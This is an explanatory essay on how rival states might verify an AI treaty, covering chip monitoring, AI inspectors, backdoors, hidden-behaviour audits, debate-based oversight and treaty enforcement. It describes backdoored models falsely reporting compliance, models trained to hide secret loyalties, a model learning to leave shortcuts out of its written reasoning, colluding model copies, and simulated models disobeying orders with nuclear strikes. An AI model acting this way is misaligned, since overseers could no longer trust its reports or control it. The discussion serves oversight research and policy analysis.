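The most detailed proposal for combining these pieces is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported that the plan would delay AI far more capable than humans until 2040. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centres, and each country could audit the other's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, says the group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records would help locate the rest.

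The author thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years, a much more optimistic estimate than the Oxford report's five. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts the cost of the first hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. Monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These sums are small compared with the cost of the data centres, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

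One of the plan's methods is crude but reveals very little, and the host would not have to show anyone its code. Training a large model requires racks of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. If inspectors removed the fast connections between racks and capped the remaining ones at ten megabytes a second, sending a single update for a model of a trillion bytes would take more than a day. The method's weakness is that researchers are developing ways to train with less frequent data exchanges, though nobody knows how well these would work at the largest scale.

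Secret sites are a greater worry. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures imply that the central estimate was about a third of China's AI computing power. American sales records would be of little help in tracing those chips. China would have to declare them, and the United States would struggle to tell whether the declaration was complete.

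Hiding the work on ordinary devices would be much harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

### Limits on computing power and better algorithms

A treaty that counts chips or calculations is useful only if those counts are a good guide to what an AI can do. Daley warns that more efficient algorithms weaken this link, so a training run within the treaty's limit could produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve rapidly.

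Even a small hidden stock of chips could matter. The table shows how long stocks of different sizes would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, an example of a large training run. It assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and averages 40% of that in training. It also assumes that China's total stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.9 million H100s, a figure inferred from Epoch AI's estimates.

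| Chips hidden | H100 equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of China's total | 1,900 | About 4 years |
| 1.5% of China's total | 28,000 | About 100 days |
| As many as smugglers brought in | 660,000 | 4 to 5 days |

So the 1.5% that Plan A expects to miss could be enough for a training run of this size, if the cheater could keep the chips working together. Better algorithms would make the resulting model more capable. Plan A nevertheless estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both can be true because training one model takes much less computing power than the experiments needed to develop its successors, and the monitored projects would be advancing too. But Plan A would also make companies publish their training methods, which a hidden project could use.

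Limits on single training runs look especially fragile. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ within two years to hold capabilities steady. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run by doing more computation when it answers. He still thinks training runs are worth monitoring for now as a source of warning. Scher and colleagues pair their limits on computing with restrictions on dangerous research, but research ideas are much harder to inspect than chips in a warehouse.

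Limits on a country's total stock of chips should work better. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on the amount of computing power available. Keeping most of the chips under inspection would therefore slow a secret research programme, even if it could not stop the country from building one forbidden model.

### When better inspection makes a deal harder

Daley's main objection is that better monitoring can make an agreement less likely. Records of chip use could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A rival could work out a laboratory's schedule by combining even a series of yes-or-no answers with satellite images, hiring records and scientific papers, and it could store the data until it had a better AI to analyse it. The host fears this and restricts access, which leaves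 more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets.

The sealed system weakens this argument but doesn't remove it. If the system almost always answers "compliant", its answers reveal very little. The number and timing of the hashes could reveal more, so the parties might have to report them in fixed batches or add meaningless traffic to hide the pattern. Daley wants inspection systems to let the host check exactly what they collected, kept and disclosed, but he considers this unproven against a determined state.

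Plan A would instead make many of the secrets public. Companies would publish their research but keep customers' conversations private. Inspectors would have less to expose, but the leading country would lose more from publishing than the others would, so it would have less reason to take part.

Daley also points out that the scientists who prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban spent two decades developing and testing ideas together. AI would need much shorter cycles of joint testing, which could start before governments agree on a treaty. If a system detects a forbidden model only after someone has trained and copied it, the warning comes too late.

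## Whether rivals could trust an AI inspector, and what would enforce the treaty

An AI inspector that sees a host's secrets and reports a single answer is useful only if both governments believe the answer. In 2024 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Shulman how the United States and China could come to trust the same model. Shulman said this would be relatively easy once the technology was mature, because each side could train its own adviser from textbook knowledge without relying on the other's. If people with opposed interests trained advisers separately and got the same answers, the agreement would be evidence that the answers were right. He compared it to scientists of different religions, who have different creation stories but agree on when the dinosaurs lived.

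Trust is harder to establish earlier, when one country is well ahead. The country behind cannot judge the leader's AI for itself. The leader may refuse to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, because they give it much of its bargaining power. Shulman thinks a deal on the pace of AI would also be most valuable in this early period.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes software or an AI model change its behaviour when it receives a secret signal. An AI inspector with a backdoor could report honestly for years, then declare a forbidden project compliant when it sees a certain phrase in a file. Shulman compared the problem to Microsoft Windows. Russia or China can buy a copy and search it for flaws, but their agencies cannot hope to find them all.

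Testing alone won't find a well-chosen password. If the password were eight random words from a list of 2,000, there would be about 2.6 × 10²⁶ possibilities, and a tester trying a billion a second would need 8 billion years to try them all.

Wiblin suggested that both sides could inspect the training data and then retrain the model from scratch to confirm that the result matched. Shulman thought this was too optimistic. People have planted vulnerabilities in open-source software, where anyone can read the code, and he doubted that even a record of every change and every team meeting would be enough. He still thought such records would help, because they give a conspirator more chances to slip up.

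It might be easier to make a backdoor harmless than to find it. Shulman mentioned extra training that would stop it from controlling the AI's behaviour, and a majority vote among several systems. If three inspectors voted and only one had a backdoor, the other two would outvote it. But the vote would not protect a country if the same saboteur had tampered with two of them. A country that is behind in AI may also struggle to supply even one good inspector.

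Governments have reasons to work on this problem even without a treaty. Shulman pointed out that a contractor supplying AI to the US military could in principle give a code word that would make the military stop working for the United States. He said governments should want to be able to rule this out almost regardless of what else they use AI for.

### Searching for hidden aims

The largest published test of such searches is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of 56 versions of an open model one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could use only ordinary conversation, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second AI to produce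 varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

A stronger investigator might improve on these figures, since the one tested was a small model by the standards of late 2026. But states would soon reject an inspector that made ten accusations to get one right. Every model in the test had something to hide, so the results don't show how often the investigator would accuse an innocent one.

Shulman hopes researchers will be able to look inside a model and see what it believes. In this test, tools that examined the models' internal workings did worse than the best ways of questioning the models. The tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models and made almost no difference on another. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how well a model kept its secret depended heavily on how it had been trained, and an inspector might not know how a model was trained.

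A newer method did much better on a narrower test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes the method, which retrains a model for a short time while changing only a limited number of its parameters. The researchers screened 13 of the AuditBench models, kept the seven that clearly showed their hidden behaviour when given the right prompts, and exposed it in all seven. With so few models, the true success rate could be as low as about 65% (at 95% confidence). The method also requires access to the weights, which the leading country is least willing to give. The two countries might solve this by running the test in a sealed room on the leading country's territory.

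### Cross-examination by a weaker AI

Shulman's partial remedy lets the country that is behind use the leader's AI without trusting it. Checking an argument can be easier than finding it, so a weaker AI that its owner trusts could question the stronger one and accept only what it can check. To make lies hard to sustain, the stronger AI would have to register its hypotheses before an experiment, people would film the experiment, and the weaker AI would look for contradictions between the answers. Shulman suggested testing these rules by training a strong AI to lie while obeying them. If it could not get a lie past a weaker judge, the rules would be good enough for an AI of unknown loyalty.

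*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a person accepts an AI's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If a false claim has at most an even chance of passing each check, its chance of passing ten independent checks is less than one in a thousand. But someone has to break the question into parts that can be checked. That is possible for a mathematical proof and perhaps for a claim about how many chips a data centre used, but much harder for a claim that a laboratory's research is peaceful.

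Most of the experimental evidence comes from debates, in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true answer and another for a false one. The debates raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half to hold a mistaken general belief about the subject. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not improve.

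AI judges gained less from the debates. In one set of trials, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been due to chance. The parties to a treaty that relied on an AI judge would therefore need to test that particular judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's work. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a second copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison setup, the first model defended its solution unopposed.

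| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Weaker judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points (not significant) |
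| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The Gemini result is encouraging for Shulman's idea, because the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight and still benefited. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. A single good criticism gave the judge most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

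In Shulman's hard case, the country that is behind lacks what made these debates work, a second AI as strong as the leader's. It would have to question a single advocate, which did not help the people in the study by Carro and colleagues. It could ask the leader for two copies of the same model and have them debate each other, as both studies did, but two copies with the same backdoor could lie together. The alternatives are to borrow a strong AI critic from a third country or to ask only questions whose answers a weaker AI can check unaided.

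The gap in ability between the inspecting AI and the AI it questions also matters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others that measured how well weaker AIs oversee stronger ones in four games. At a gap where the stronger AI would normally win about ten times as often as it lost, the overseers succeeded in about 52% of debates but only 10% of attempts to catch backdoors hidden in code. Success fell further as the gap grew. Cross-examination may therefore help a country a few months behind much more than one several years behind.

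### Whether AI is easier to examine than people

Shulman's argument rests on the premise that AI can be more transparent than people. One reason to think so is that many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an inspector can read it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a case in which this written reasoning became misleading. During one training run, engineers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

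If a company can accidentally teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, a government could do it on purpose. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have become more confident as it became less reliable evidence. But the case also supports part of Shulman's premise, because Google could measure how often the model took shortcuts without mentioning them. AI seems easier to experiment on than people, but a model's account of itself may be no more trustworthy than a person's. Inspectors would also need the training records to check whether anyone had penalised the reasoning.

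Rivals would also have to agree on what the evidence means. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with the missiles covered by the INF Treaty. Inspectors X-rayed missiles at Votkinsk and could also tell the SS-20 from the SS-25 by measuring neutrons, and experts on either side could confirm the neutron reading. AI has no equivalent measurement yet, and methods for examining a model's internal workings don't produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

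### What happened after the breaches

Even with perfect evidence, governments would still have to decide how to respond. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and accused the United States of building missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russian officials displayed what they said was the disputed missile's launch canister and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, just below the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. The United States did not attend, because no one could tell from a canister on display how far the missile flew.

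The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side had inspectors who could help settle the argument. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and within three weeks tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned. Withdrawing punished Russia by removing the limits on American missiles, but it did not remove Russia's missiles.

The breach of New START was easier to detect. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The United States declared this a violation in January 2023. The following month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would keep to the limits on weapons. The United States responded by withholding its own data. This was the kind of tit-for-tat Shulman recommends, but it left both sides knowing less about each other. The treaty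 expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Both, like the dispute over Krasnoyarsk, lasted longer than an AI treaty might allow. One alternative is for rivals to sabotage a project that threatens to dominate them, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal that Fujimoto and Benz describe. Sabotage would work faster than sanctions, but an attack on another country's data centres could start a war, and the attacker would still need to find the right data centres.

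### A treaty that stops violations itself

Shulman argued that a ban on automated armies, like a ban on nuclear weapons, would need a system in which "any attempt to break that arrangement is itself stopped." He was discussing how security forces run by AI could defend a constitution. They would have to refuse an order to overthrow democracy and also resist illegal reprogramming, because otherwise the person giving the order could reprogramme them to obey. He applied the same idea to an AI developed jointly by several countries, which would have to keep to the agreed terms and not betray the project for any one of them.

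A shared AI that controlled the data centres could refuse to start a forbidden training run, rather than leaving countries to punish it afterwards. The violator would then never gain the strength to withstand sanctions. However, the AI could do nothing about chips it did not control. A backdoor in the enforcer would also be worse than one in an inspector, because it could give one country control of everything the enforcer guards rather than just produce a false report.

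The reliability of current AI is also a problem. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to the British prime minister in which the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Fujimoto and Benz also describe simulated international crises in which all five language models tested tended to escalate. In a later study, newer models sometimes disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, and simulations may not show how a model would act in a real war, but no government would want an enforcer with that record.

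### Bad rules that last

If the technology did become reliable, the opposite danger would be institutions that last too long. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could allow institutions to pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want different things, but an AI can be copied exactly, and later copies can be compared with the original. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes the same possibility, in which decision-makers write a constitution, make enforcing it the AI's goal, and give the AI the power to do so.

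The objection is that such an institution would protect bad terms just as reliably as good ones. A treaty written in a hurry could lock in the advantages of whoever was ahead at the time, and rulers could use it to make themselves impossible to remove. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union collapsed because Gorbachev reached the top of the system while thinking it was terrible in many ways, and was unwilling to hold it together by force. Gorbachev also agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. A ruling party that used AI to select and shape its successors for loyalty might never produce another leader like him.

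Shulman replies that no single faction should set the rules. He wants several parties to examine the AI's principles together, a large supermajority to approve them, and any change to require broad support. He gave the example of the US Federal Election Commission, which includes members of both main parties because neither would trust a referee chosen by the other. He was speaking mainly about protecting democracy within a country, but he said authority over AI should reflect multiple countries as well as multiple factions.

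Requiring a supermajority would make bad rules harder to adopt, but also harder to repeal. If ten countries need eight votes to set or change a rule, any three can block a bad one, but three that benefit from a bad rule already in place can also block its repeal. Between two superpowers, a supermajority means that both agree. Governments can also vote for terms that their own citizens never accepted.

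An expiry date would limit the damage, since the parties would have to approve the rules again. But if relations are poor when the date comes, the limits may lapse, as New START's did. A compromise would be to let the substantive rules expire but keep the monitoring in place, so that the parties could still see what each other was doing while they negotiated new terms.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

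Governments were not close to having such a system by the end of 2026. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies had committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Reuters reported in December that the companies were to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

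China is not a party to the accord, and a promise between a government and its own companies gives a rival no right to check anything. Audits could still be useful practice, because a company that can't show an auditor how it trained a model couldn't show a foreign inspector either.

In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain could act as an "honest broker" in drawing up global standards for the most advanced AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Trump had told the same meeting, hours earlier, that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

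UK Prime Minister Burnham hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a "Manchester Compact." According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could bring in the two countries whose agreement matters most. But the announced terms provide for independent checks on companies' models, and don't give one state the right to inspect another. They also don't specify who would choose the checkers or what would happen to a country that turned them away.
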